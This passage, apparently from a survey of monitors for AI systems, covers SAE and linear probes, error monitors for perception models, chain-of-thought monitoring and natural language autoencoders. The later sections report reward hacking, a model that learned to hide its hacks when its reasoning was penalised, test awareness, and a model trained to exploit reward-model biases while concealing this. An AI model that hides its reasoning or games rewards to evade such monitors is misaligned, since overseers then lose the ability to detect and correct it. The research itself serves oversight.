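Two later papers used artificial data built from known features. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), ordinary probes detected the true features with an average F1 of 0.974, a score that combines precision and recall, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well without finding the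 features that produced them. Newer designs have not closed the gap on real data either. The design in *Shaped SAEs* (2026) clearly beat older SAEs on one benchmark but was only marginally better on the 113 datasets.

### What SAE features can still offer

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) accepts that SAEs may be worse at detecting known concepts, but proposes using them to find concepts nobody has specified, such as an unexpected cause of bias in a model's outputs.

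When Smith and colleagues looked at the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests, they found one that seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the data and found that some harmless requests were questions, but every harmful one was an instruction. A probe trained on this data might have learned to treat questions as safe. The researchers corrected this and other formatting differences before running their comparison, so the linear probe's excellent results are partly due to the SAE.

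Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. In one dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, a feature for punctuation predicted the source well because ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop. In a well-known grammar dataset, a feature for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels and was usually right when it did. A vote among three language models differed from the labels on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences.

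But ordinary probes revealed both problems too. When a linear probe was run over 2.8 million tokens of other text, punctuation activated it most strongly. Checking sentences where a linear probe disagreed with the grammar labels turned up many of the same mistakes. The SAE's advantage was mostly convenience, since its features already had labels and a single search could find several separate patterns. That may be enough reason for a designer who is short of time to use an SAE, and it can be one made for a different model, because the faults are in the data.

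SAE probes are also easier to inspect. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) compares probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The SAE probe was less accurate than a probe on the raw activations, but it relied on a few strong features, while the raw-activation probe spread its weight over thousands of numbers. In principle, a designer could read the list of features and delete the irrelevant ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model do this, the AUC on shifted data rose by 0.02 on one task and 0.05 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it.

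Later work shows that ordinary probes can partly cope when bad examples are scarce, as they would be if a model misbehaved only rarely. This is another case where SAEs might seem useful. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe, including SAE probes, on one to ten positive examples. Using many negative examples, rather than the same number as positive ones, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 for both spam and dishonest answers. Having a language model write one or two variations of each positive example helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but ten or twenty variations made the probes worse. But spam is an easy concept for a language model, so this may not hold for subtler misbehaviour.

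Without unsafe examples, the designer cannot train an ordinary probe, and the latest evidence is more favourable to SAEs. Chen and colleagues built detectors from safe requests only. One version groups the safe requests by their SAE features, finds the group closest to a new request, and raises an alarm if the request is too far from that group's centre. Across six models, this version had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.94. Among methods that use no unsafe examples, SAE-based detectors were the best on four of the models and close to the best on the other two. In earlier work by Johnston and colleagues, SAE features were no better than plain distance between activations.

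The advantage was often small. On one model, the better of the two SAE detectors scored 0.92 and a standard distance measure scored 0.84, but on two others the difference was only 0.003. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe requests scored between 0.97 and 0.99. SAEs are therefore a reasonable choice for a second monitor that watches for new kinds of misuse, but these results give no reason to replace a probe for misuse that the designer can already label.

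A designer can also use the two approaches in sequence. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes looking for important SAE features in conversations where a model behaved worryingly, then using those features as probes on other conversations. The main difficulty is that even a short conversation can activate thousands of features, many of which concern syntax or particular words.

They therefore trained an SAE on activations averaged over a whole turn of the conversation. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 was the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active features of a normal SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the averaged SAE was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77% of the time, although those features were worse for telling turns apart.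 These preliminary results measure how well the features describe a turn, not how accurately a monitor would work.

### What the designer had to know about the model

None of the probe designers needed to know how the model recognises an attack, but they did need to know roughly where in the model to measure. The most useful layer was usually in the middle or later part. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through Gemini, McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of 80 in Llama, and Tillman and Mossing got the best results about three quarters of the way through GPT-4o. Designers who searched for the best layer trained probes on several and compared the results. This takes little work, so an explanation of what each layer does would not save much.

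A designer who knew in advance at which token the model collects information could use a smaller probe and fewer examples. In Gemma, Smith and colleagues got nearly their best results from a single token, the marker at the end of the user's turn, and they suspect that the model collects information about the whole request there. Tillman and Mossing likewise found that the last token was best for judging the sentiment of film reviews, and that including other tokens mostly added noise. The designer would still have to check that the same token worked for long inputs, where the Gemini study found the largest failures.

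The harmless cases that look harmful required more expertise in the subject, but not in the model. For Gemini, cybersecurity experts chose and labelled requests such as one to explain how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. Smith and colleagues made difficult cases by putting a harmful request inside a harmless task, such as counting the words in it. A probe that responds only to vocabulary will flag these too.

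## Choosing what to watch in perception and tabular models

A probe for cyberattacks learns from examples of attacks, but the designer of a monitor for a pedestrian detector rarely has a comparable set of the detector's mistakes. A good detector makes few mistakes on the images she has, and the worst ones may come from conditions nobody photographed. Many monitors for perception models therefore learn only what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when something departs from it. Several of the signals they can compare with normal operation come from research on explanations, including which neurons are active, which pixels matter and which concepts the network represents.

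### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the purpose of such monitors is to stop wrong answers. Researchers have often tested them by mixing ordinary test images with images from another source and counting how many of the foreign ones the monitor flags. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues consider this the wrong test because a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly or get a familiar one wrong.

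One of their examples is a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. It classifies 93.7% of the original test images correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers double their brightness. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 images of each kind and flags exactly the brightened ones. It detects every unfamiliar image without false alarms, but it catches only 196 of the network's 259 errors (76% recall) and discards 804 correct answers.

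Guérin and colleagues simulated such a perfect detector in 54 scenarios, pairing each of 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two types of network. Even when the unfamiliar images showed objects that the network had no class for, so that every answer to them was wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most scenarios. It did worse with altered images and with adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes designed to fool the network. The choice of test also changed which of six real monitors looked best, so a designer who picked the best one at spotting unfamiliar images might not get the one that caught the most errors.

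*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* adopts the same definition of a good monitor. The definition's main limit is that a labelled test set contains only the kinds of error that somebody thought to collect, so Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar images in the test.

It can also make sense to reject some inputs whatever the network would have answered. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Two of their monitors run before the network does. The first rejects any image taken outside the permitted approach path, and the second rejects images with unusual brightness, colour or detail. A third monitor checks the network's activations, and they say that monitors of this kind should always be judged by whether the network's answer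 was right. Nobody can tell from odd activations whether the image was strange or the network misread an ordinary one, so counting the strange images caught would not measure what the monitor does. Guérin co-wrote the paper, and treating the monitors differently in this way seems a sensible refinement of his argument.

By this standard, the designer of the braking car's monitor should measure how many of the detector's false pedestrian detections the monitor rejects, and how many correct ones, rather than how many odd images it rejects.

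### On-off patterns of neurons

In many networks a neuron outputs zero unless its combined input is positive, so at any moment it is either off or on. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, turn this into a monitor in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the finished network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, store the on-off patterns that these images produce in a layer near the output.
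3. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in no more than a chosen number of neurons. This number of differences is the Hamming distance.
4. In use, look up each new image's pattern in the set for the class that the network has chosen, and raise an alarm if it is missing.

Suppose the layer has four neurons, and two training images of pedestrians give the outputs (0.8, 2.1, 0, 0.3) and (1.2, 0.4, 0, 0). The monitor stores the patterns 1101 and 1100. A new image gives the pattern 1111, which differs from 1101 in one neuron. Another gives 0010, which differs from the nearest stored pattern, 1100, in three. If the designer allows one difference, the monitor accepts 1111 and raises an alarm for 0010.

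The monitor's usefulness depends on how many differences it allows. Four neurons have 16 possible patterns. The monitor accepts 2 of them if it allows no differences, 8 if it allows one, 14 if it allows two and all 16 if it allows three, so with three it can never raise an alarm.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits and misclassifies 1.19% of the validation images. They monitored a layer of 40 neurons and reported the share of flagged images that the network had misclassified. The recall and false positive rate can be calculated from their figures.

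| Differences allowed | Images flagged | Flagged images that were errors | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.7% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.9% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.7% | 16% | 0.4% |

With two differences allowed, the monitor rarely raises an alarm and misses 84% of the errors, though nearly a third of its alarms are correct. It did better in a second test, on stop signs. Allowing three differences instead of none cut the share of flagged images from 32.9% to 4.6%, and more than half of the remaining alarms were correct. But the percentages are consistent with a set of only 240 images, with 8 of 79 alarms correct when no differences were allowed and 6 of 11 when three were, so a few images either way would change the result.

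The method uses very little explanation. Its designer relies on the general finding that neurons near the output respond to high-level features, but does not need to know which features each neuron responds to. The data structure that stores the patterns can handle only about 200 neurons, so for larger layers Cheng and colleagues use attribution to select the neurons whose values most affect the chosen class. On the stop signs, they monitored a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons.

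They also point out that when the monitor reports a new pattern, it is a certainty rather than a statistical guess that no correctly classified training image of that class produced that pattern or one within the allowed distance. They expect this to make certification easier. However, the guarantee covers only the training data, and most of the alarms in the digit test were for images that the network had classified correctly.

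The main weakness of the patterns is that they ignore how strongly a neuron responds. An output of 0.01 and one of 50 both count as on. Giving each neuron more than one bit would help, but Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 review that the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. Another solution is to store the range of each neuron's values. In the four-neuron example, the first neuron's outputs for pedestrians ran from 0.8 to 1.2, so a new image that gave 9 would pass the pattern check but fall outside the range. Together, the neurons' ranges form a box. One box around all the training images may be mostly empty space, so *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) first groups the images by the Hamming distance between their patterns and then draws a box around each group.

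In the 54 scenarios of Guérin and colleagues, a simple box monitor caught 75% of the errors on average (recall), and 68% of its alarms were correct (precision). Building the boxes only from training images that the network classified correctly, as Cheng and colleagues had done with patterns, raised recall to 77% with almost no loss of precision. Dario and colleagues chose a box monitor of this kind for the runway detector, so researchers still use the idea, though with values instead of on-off patterns.

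### Heatmaps as a failure score

Engineers usually look at heatmaps after a failure, one at a time or in clusters. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) computes them while the car is driving. The test system is DAVE-2, an Nvidia network that turns each camera image into a steering angle. In normal driving, its heatmaps are bright along the edges of the road. Shortly before the car leaves the road, some of the brightness may move to the background.

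ThirdEye makes 20 noisy copies of each image, computes a heatmap for each copy and averages the heatmaps. It reduces the result to one number using either the average brightness, the change in brightness since the previous image, or a second network's error in reconstructing the heatmap. The monitor takes the highest score in each period of about one second. The designer sets the threshold using only normal driving, at a level that should produce false alarms in 5% of these periods.

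The researchers collected 349 failures in a driving simulator. About a third came from rain, snow, fog or darkness, which the network had not seen in training. The rest occurred in sunshine, with copies of the network that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for example by mislabelling training data. They scored each monitor by F3, which combines precision and recall but gives much more weight to recall. The two best versions of ThirdEye averaged 85 out of 100. SelfOracle, an earlier monitor, scored 57. Like the braking car's monitor, it rebuilds the camera image and measures the error.

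One of those two best versions makes little use of location, which is what a person would look for in a heatmap. The paper's change score subtracts each pixel's previous value from its new one and averages the results, which gives the change in average brightness regardless of location. If a heatmap of four pixels goes from (8, 8, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 8, 8) because the network has switched from using the road to using the trees, the score is zero. The total strength of the heatmap, which measures how sensitive the steering is to small changes in the image, was enough for this version to succeed, so its success doesn't show that watching which parts of the image the network uses predicts failures.

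An earlier attempt used a second network to learn what matters in the heatmaps. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports that a network trained to predict the size of the steering error was more accurate with heatmaps than with camera images.

Two of ThirdEye's developers later took part in a comparison that was less favourable to it. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) added monitors based on uncertainty. The best was an ensemble, which is several copies of the driving network, each trained from different random starting values. If five copies output steering angles between 2 and 3 degrees, the situation is probably familiar, but if the angles range from −10 to 12 degrees, the monitor raises an alarm. The researchers tested all the monitors on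 265 failures from the same simulations, used the best threshold for each monitor, and corrected the length of the time periods for differences in frame rate. The table shows the average F3 scores for warnings one to three seconds before a failure.

| Signal | Severe weather and darkness | Milder weather | Damaged networks | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among 50 networks | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
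| Disagreement among 5 networks | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Error in rebuilding the camera image (SelfOracle) | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| Heatmap change (ThirdEye) | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |

ThirdEye did worse than SelfOracle overall, and only about a quarter of its alarms were correct, but it did much better on the damaged networks. This fits how the two monitors work. SelfOracle sees only the camera image, so it has little to react to in sunny weather when the fault is in the network. ThirdEye reads the network itself, which helps with such faults.

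The ensembles did better still, but this part of the comparison needs care because they consisted of newly trained, sound networks that scored recorded images. On drives with a damaged network, they were probably reacting to the odd positions into which it had steered the car. If all the members of an ensemble shared the same fault, they might agree even as the car left the road.

Heatmaps are also slower to compute, which matters because Heyn and colleagues found that the resources a monitor needs are a concern in cars. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor and one of 50 took 17.7 milliseconds, while ThirdEye was 105 times slower than the ensembles. If that figure refers to the five-network version, ThirdEye needs about a quarter of a second per image, and a car at 30 miles per hour travels 3.5 metres in that time. On this evidence, a designer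 who can train a few extra copies of her network has little reason to choose heatmaps as a signal, although all of the evidence comes from one driving network in one simulator.

### Concepts that should match the answer

If a network classifies an image as a truck, its activations should represent concepts such as wheels and metal, but not ears. A monitor could check this, and unlike the signals discussed so far, the result could also show a responder in words what was wrong. The difficulty has been finding these concepts in the activations, which used to require people to label thousands of images by concept.

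Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, avoid the labelling by borrowing from CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as lists of numbers in such a way that a picture and its description get similar lists. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, build a monitor on this idea for a network that sorts photographs into ten classes of vehicles and animals:

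1. They train a simple linear map that converts the network's activations for an image into CLIP's representation of the same image.
2. They represent each of 18 concepts, such as "metallic" or "ears", by the average of CLIP's representations of several captions that mention it.
3. For each new image, they check which concept in every possible pair its converted activations resemble more. For a truck, "metallic" should beat "ears".
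4. They compare the results with those typical of right and of wrong answers for the class that the network chose, and raise an alarm if the wrong ones are more similar.

They first used the concepts to find out where errors arise. In one case the network classified a ship as a dog, although its converted activations still indicated a ship, so the error arose in the network's last step. In another case the activations themselves wrongly indicated a frog. Of the 145 errors they could analyse, 84 arose in the last step and 61 were already present in the activations. A monitor that only checks whether the concepts match the answer can catch the first kind of error but not the second, because the concepts and the answer are then wrong in the same way. Adversarial attacks mostly corrupt the activations, so Hu and colleagues compare the whole set of results with those of known attacks instead of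 looking only at the concepts that belong to the class.

The monitor detected 68% to 74% of the images altered by three of four common types of attack, with false positive rates between 5% and 21%. It detected only 10% of those altered by the fourth type, but these attacks rarely fooled the network.

The results for ordinary errors are hard to interpret. The paper's introduction gives a detection accuracy of about 80%, but the detailed results give an overall recall of 16.3%. They also give a recall between 50% and 100% for each of the ten classes, which is inconsistent because overall recall cannot be lower than the recall for every class. Only about 40 errors were available for the test, or four per class. The false alarm rate also varied widely, and the monitor rejected 92% of the correct answers for horses.

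A simpler use of CLIP would probably have worked much better. CLIP can classify the photographs itself, and it was right on 145 of the 163 test images that the network got wrong. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the two disagreed would therefore have caught at least 89% of the errors. Since CLIP's overall accuracy was 98.8%, the monitor would have raised false alarms on only about 1% of the network's correct answers. Hu and colleagues object that CLIP is too demanding to run alongside the network, whereas the linear map needs almost no computation. That is a fair reason to look for a signal that needs less computation, but a designer should then compare the concept check with other second opinions that need little computation.

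The concept names are also only approximate. The network's activations often failed the comparison of "metallic" with "tail" even on trucks it classified correctly. A responder told that a truck lacked metal might look for a nonexistent fault.

A more recent design extracts features from the network and then sorts them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) study a network that locates the corners of a runway, and split its activations into 512 features with a method similar to a sparse autoencoder. Their images come from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite photographs. They assume that a feature active equally often in all four sources concerns the runway, while a feature active mostly in one source concerns that source's visual style. The image patches that activate some of the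 features support this assumption, showing runway markings and edges for the first group and rendering quirks for the second.

The monitor then records which features are on and which are off, as Cheng and colleagues did with neurons. It treats every image as untrusted by default, and an active feature on its list can raise trust in the image but never lower it. A list of 34 features was enough for an AUC of 0.96, and 78% of those features belonged to the runway group. An aviation inspector could look through 34 features with example pictures, but could not look through the raw activations in the same way.

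However, the images the monitor learned to reject were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. The test shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is in view, which is much easier than detecting when the network has misplaced the corners. Valentin and colleagues call their method "out-of-model-scope" detection, the term Guérin and colleagues use for catching errors, but did not measure how many errors it catches.

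They also trained a second version of the network from scratch. Its average error on new images was 7.4 pixels, compared with 4.4 for the main version, but the share of its output that depended on runway features was almost the same, at 80% compared with 82%. An inspector who relied on this share would have rated the two networks about equally good.

### Shifts in which inputs matter

A tabular model takes a row of named values, such as a patient's measurements, instead of an image. Some methods for image models also work on tabular ones. *Prophecy* (2025), a tool that learns rules about neuron activations, works on both images and a diabetes dataset. At several layers of the network, it extracts one set of rules associated with correct answers and another associated with wrong ones. For each new case, it counts how many rules of each type apply and predicts that the answer is correct or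 incorrect based on the larger count. If the counts are tied, it reports "uncertain".

When inputs are named, a monitor can also track the average attribution of each one. A change in these averages is called attribution drift, as when blood glucose mattered most in the training data but age matters most this month. Cloud services such as Amazon SageMaker offer monitors for it.

SageMaker's monitor ranks the inputs by their average attribution, once for the training data and once for recent live data. It then compares the rankings with a score borrowed from the evaluation of search engines, normalised discounted cumulative gain:

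score = [Σᵢ *a*(*l*ᵢ) / log₂(*i* + 1)] / [Σᵢ *a*(*t*ᵢ) / log₂(*i* + 1)]

Here *t*ᵢ is the input in position *i* of the training ranking, *l*ᵢ is the input in position *i* of the live ranking, and *a* is an input's attribution in the training data. Dividing by the logarithm makes the top positions count more. The score is 1 if the order has not changed, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score falls below 0.90.

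A model that predicts diabetes from glucose, body mass index (BMI) and age might have training attributions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The divisors for the three positions are 1, 1.585 and 2, so the denominator is 0.6 + 0.19 + 0.05 = 0.84. If a faulty connection to the laboratory replaces every glucose value with the average, glucose no longer distinguishes patients and drops to last place, so the live order becomes BMI, age, glucose. The numerator is then 0.3 + 0.06 + 0.3 = 0.66, which gives a score of 0.79, and the monitor raises an alarm. If only BMI and age had changed places, the score would have been 0.97 and the monitor would not have raised an alarm, which is reasonable because neither matters much to this model.

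The score uses the order of the live attributions but not their size. If the three live values were 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 in the original order, the score would still be 1, even though glucose had lost most of its lead. If the training attributions had been that close together, completely reversing the order would have lowered the score only to 0.98. A fixed threshold of 0.90 is therefore stricter for some models than for others, and for some it can never produce an alarm.

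A more basic weakness is that attributions depend only on the model and its inputs. Suppose a new drug greatly reduces the risk for people with high glucose. The patients' measurements at the time of prediction are the same as before, so the model makes the same predictions with the same attributions, and the score stays at 1 while errors increase. If a clinic instead starts to see much older patients, the ranking changes and the monitor raises an alarm, although the model may still predict their outcomes well. Only the patients' later diagnoses can show whether the predictions were right. The score also can't identify a single wrong prediction, because it describes a whole batch.

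If the model has not changed, attribution drift always starts with a change in the inputs, which a designer can look for directly. A check that glucose readings still vary from patient to patient would have caught the faulty connection sooner and with less work. Attribution is more useful for deciding which of many such changes deserve attention. In a model with 200 inputs, a few will drift every week, and a responder would do well to start with those the model relies on most.

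## Monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal state as text

A reviewer who receives a flagged chat with a probe score of 0.93 cannot tell from the score what was suspicious. If the monitor instead produced the sentence "the user calls this homework but names a real company's server", the reviewer could check it against the conversation. The designer could search thousands of such sentences for patterns. Another language model could also read them and select the ones that deserve an alarm, so the same text might serve as both signal and explanation.

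The text a monitor reads can come from the model itself, if it writes down its reasoning before it answers, or from a second model that translates activations into words. Both are easy to read but not reliably true.

### The chain of thought as a signal

*CoT Monitoring* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, proposed monitoring a model's written reasoning to catch reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted. The only general remedy the researchers knew was for people to check the model's behaviour by hand, which becomes impractical as its work grows more complex. A model that reasons in writing may describe the trick it is about to use, and a second language model can look for such passages. The monitor doesn't need access to activations, so a company that buys its model from a supplier can also use this method if the supplier passes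 on the reasoning.

However, experiments support Barez and colleagues' caution about written reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The model's answer often stayed the same. In other experiments, researchers put a misleading hint in the question, and the model followed the hint without mentioning it.

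In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested how well a model's written reasoning predicts harmful answers. They used open models that had become less safe after further training on science and mathematics problems. Each monitor received a harmful request and the model's reasoning, and predicted whether the model would refuse or comply. In one example, a user asked how to smuggle drugs across a border. The model wrote that smuggling was illegal and that it shouldn't provide methods, but then listed some.

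The monitors that read the text were seven graduate students, language models such as GPT-4.1, and smaller trained classifiers. A linear probe instead used the activation at the end of the reasoning, compressed to 50 numbers. On 60 test examples, the probe had an F1 of 62 out of 100, and none of the monitors that read the text scored above 57. Students who had studied 100 labelled examples did worse than students who had seen none, apparently because they had learned to rely on superficial cues such as the length of the reasoning.

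Sixty examples are too few to establish a difference of five points, but the probe also scored higher in larger tests. On three sets of harmful requests, it scored between 69 and 74, while the best text-reading monitor scored between 52 and 65. These larger tests included only one general-purpose language model, the small GPT-4.1-nano, so a stronger one might have narrowed the gap.

Two details limit the result's usefulness to a monitor designer. Chan and colleagues calculated F1 for finding refusals, so the scores do not show how many harmful answers the probe would catch at an acceptable false positive rate. On two models derived from DeepSeek-R1, the probe also lost its advantage when the researchers compared the monitors across all thresholds. One text classifier matched it on the first model and beat it 61 to 54 on the second.

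The text-reading monitors may have done badly even where the reasoning was accurate. If a model weighs both sides and then stops, a reader can't tell from the text what it will do. The activation after the last sentence may already contain the decision.

The probe could also make predictions before the model had finished reasoning. Its F1 rose steadily from about 50 before the first sentence to between 75 and 80 at the end. Before any reasoning, it scored about as high as most text-reading monitors did after reading all of it. Chan and colleagues estimate that a monitor needs about half of the reasoning to predict reliably, which would still leave time to stop the model before it answers.

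They acknowledge that people would find the probe's decisions hard to interpret. A designer could let the probe raise the alarm and show a reviewer the written reasoning, but should show the model's answer as well. Given only the reasoning in the drug smuggling example, the reviewer would read that the model had recognised the crime and decided not to help, and might dismiss a correct alarm.

### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

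Written reasoning can also become a worse signal after the monitor is in place. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported such a case in October 2026, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during a training run. The run was small and not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

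During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer exposed to the penalty, remarks about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

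For example, suppose the model takes 1,000 shortcuts in a period at the start of training and 1,260 in an equally long period at the end. A monitor that catches every shortcut the model mentions would catch 888 at the start and 801 at the end, so its recall would fall from 89% to 64%. Anyone who looked only at the number of alarms would see a 10% drop and might conclude that the model had improved, although the number of shortcuts the model didn't mention had risen from 112 to 459.

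Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A monitor designer who relies on written reasoning therefore needs to know how the developers train the model, and has to ask again whenever they retrain it. She should also measure the monitor's recall on shortcuts found without reading the reasoning, such as by inspecting the finished code.

Reasoning may not stay informative even without such penalties. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reports that one model reasoned elaborately about the test situation after extensive reinforcement learning. Even simple questions, such as whether the model thought it was in a safety test, became difficult to answer. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark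 for it did not exist yet.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces text from the activations, so it doesn't depend on what the model chooses to write. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one in four steps, which they repeat many times:

1. They run ordinary text through the model they want to understand and record an activation from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through.
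2. The verbalizer, a copy of the same model, receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe the activation. The prompt contains a placeholder, and the activation goes in there as if it were a word. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, another copy that ends at the layer where the activation came from, reads only these passages and tries to rebuild the activation.
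4. A program measures the squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce this distance and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that led to a small one.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

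An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. Training therefore starts by fitting both copies to summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of a passage. This alone gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Later in training, a penalty for moving far from the verbalizer's initial style helps keep its text readable. The error measure doesn't require the text to be true, or even to make sense to a person.

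### What the readouts have uncovered

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The readouts mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, and even before the word "vodka", the only obvious cue in the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

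In another case, the researchers rigged the model's code-running tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The readouts suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers confirmed this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual features inside the network contribute to an answer.

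The most widely reported results concern models that suspect they are being tested. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had the opportunity to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, but did not. In the example the researchers present, its written reasoning expressed no suspicion, but a readout included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic measured this more systematically by producing readouts for 50 random tokens in each of the model's responses. A conversation counted as showing test awareness if a language model judged that at least one readout referred to a test. This happened on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and in under 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to let the company train on them. In a test of whether the model would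 do something destructive while coding, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned a test in writing.

Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was in a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed when it should. It fell or stayed the same when they made the test questions more realistic. It rose when they altered the activations to make the model more suspicious, and fell when they made the model less suspicious. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but point out that it might represent an artificial-looking prompt or a benchmark's format rather than a belief. A designer who only wants to separate test-like conversations from real ones could use the signal whichever of these it represents, but a responder who took the readout literally might draw the wrong conclusion.

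The method also missed clear cases. In the blackmail test, the readouts showed awareness less often than the written reasoning did. This was apparently because the suspicion took up a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a random sample of 50 tokens rarely included it. Even readouts from tokens next to the passage expressing the suspicion contained no sign of it. A monitor that samples tokens could likewise miss a short attack in a long input.

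The researchers also tested NLAs in an auditing game. The model under investigation had learned to exploit known biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide this. It developed odd habits as a result, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The auditor, a language model, won if it found the common reason for these habits. Without access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools. An SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the reason behind it.

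This result is more favourable to white-box tools than that of *AuditBench*, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. Success also depended on the layer the NLAs were trained on. Those trained on a later layer produced readouts about individual habits but not about reward models. A designer would have to find the right layer for each kind of behaviour she wanted to monitor.

### Invented details and running costs

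Readouts often contain false claims about the text the model has just read. For a passage on Korean historical records, for example, a readout named a source the passage did not mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the rebuilt activations became more accurate. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading for recurring themes and confirming any important finding by another method.

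The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every token of a 2,000-token conversation would produce about a million tokens of description. In May 2026, the researchers thought it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, and Anthropic ruled out large-scale monitoring of models during training. The company has since begun basing some production monitors on tools that turn activations into text.

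A cascade would reduce the amount of extra text the system has to generate. Each readout would be about as long as an answer of several hundred words. If the system produced readouts only for the 10,090 requests in a million that the monitor in the earlier example flags, it would generate about a hundredth as much extra text as it would by producing one for every request. The probe would still provide the signal, and the readout would serve as an explanation for the reviewer.

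Training also takes a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized open model, the main stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Having to train a new NLA for every update of the chat model would be a serious obstacle, but *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an NLA also works on lightly retrained versions of its original model, with noticeably worse reconstruction only for the largest model tested.

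A verbalizer might simply rewrite the text around the chosen token, in which case a monitor could read the text directly. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this as the usual objection to such methods, and *Verbalizing Activation Differences* offers some evidence on it. Both papers use models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences* gave the verbalizer the difference between the activations of such a model and those of the original, and the readouts contained the secret word for most of the models. The word wasn't in the text, so the verbalizer had not merely copied it, though it might have guessed some words from the hints.

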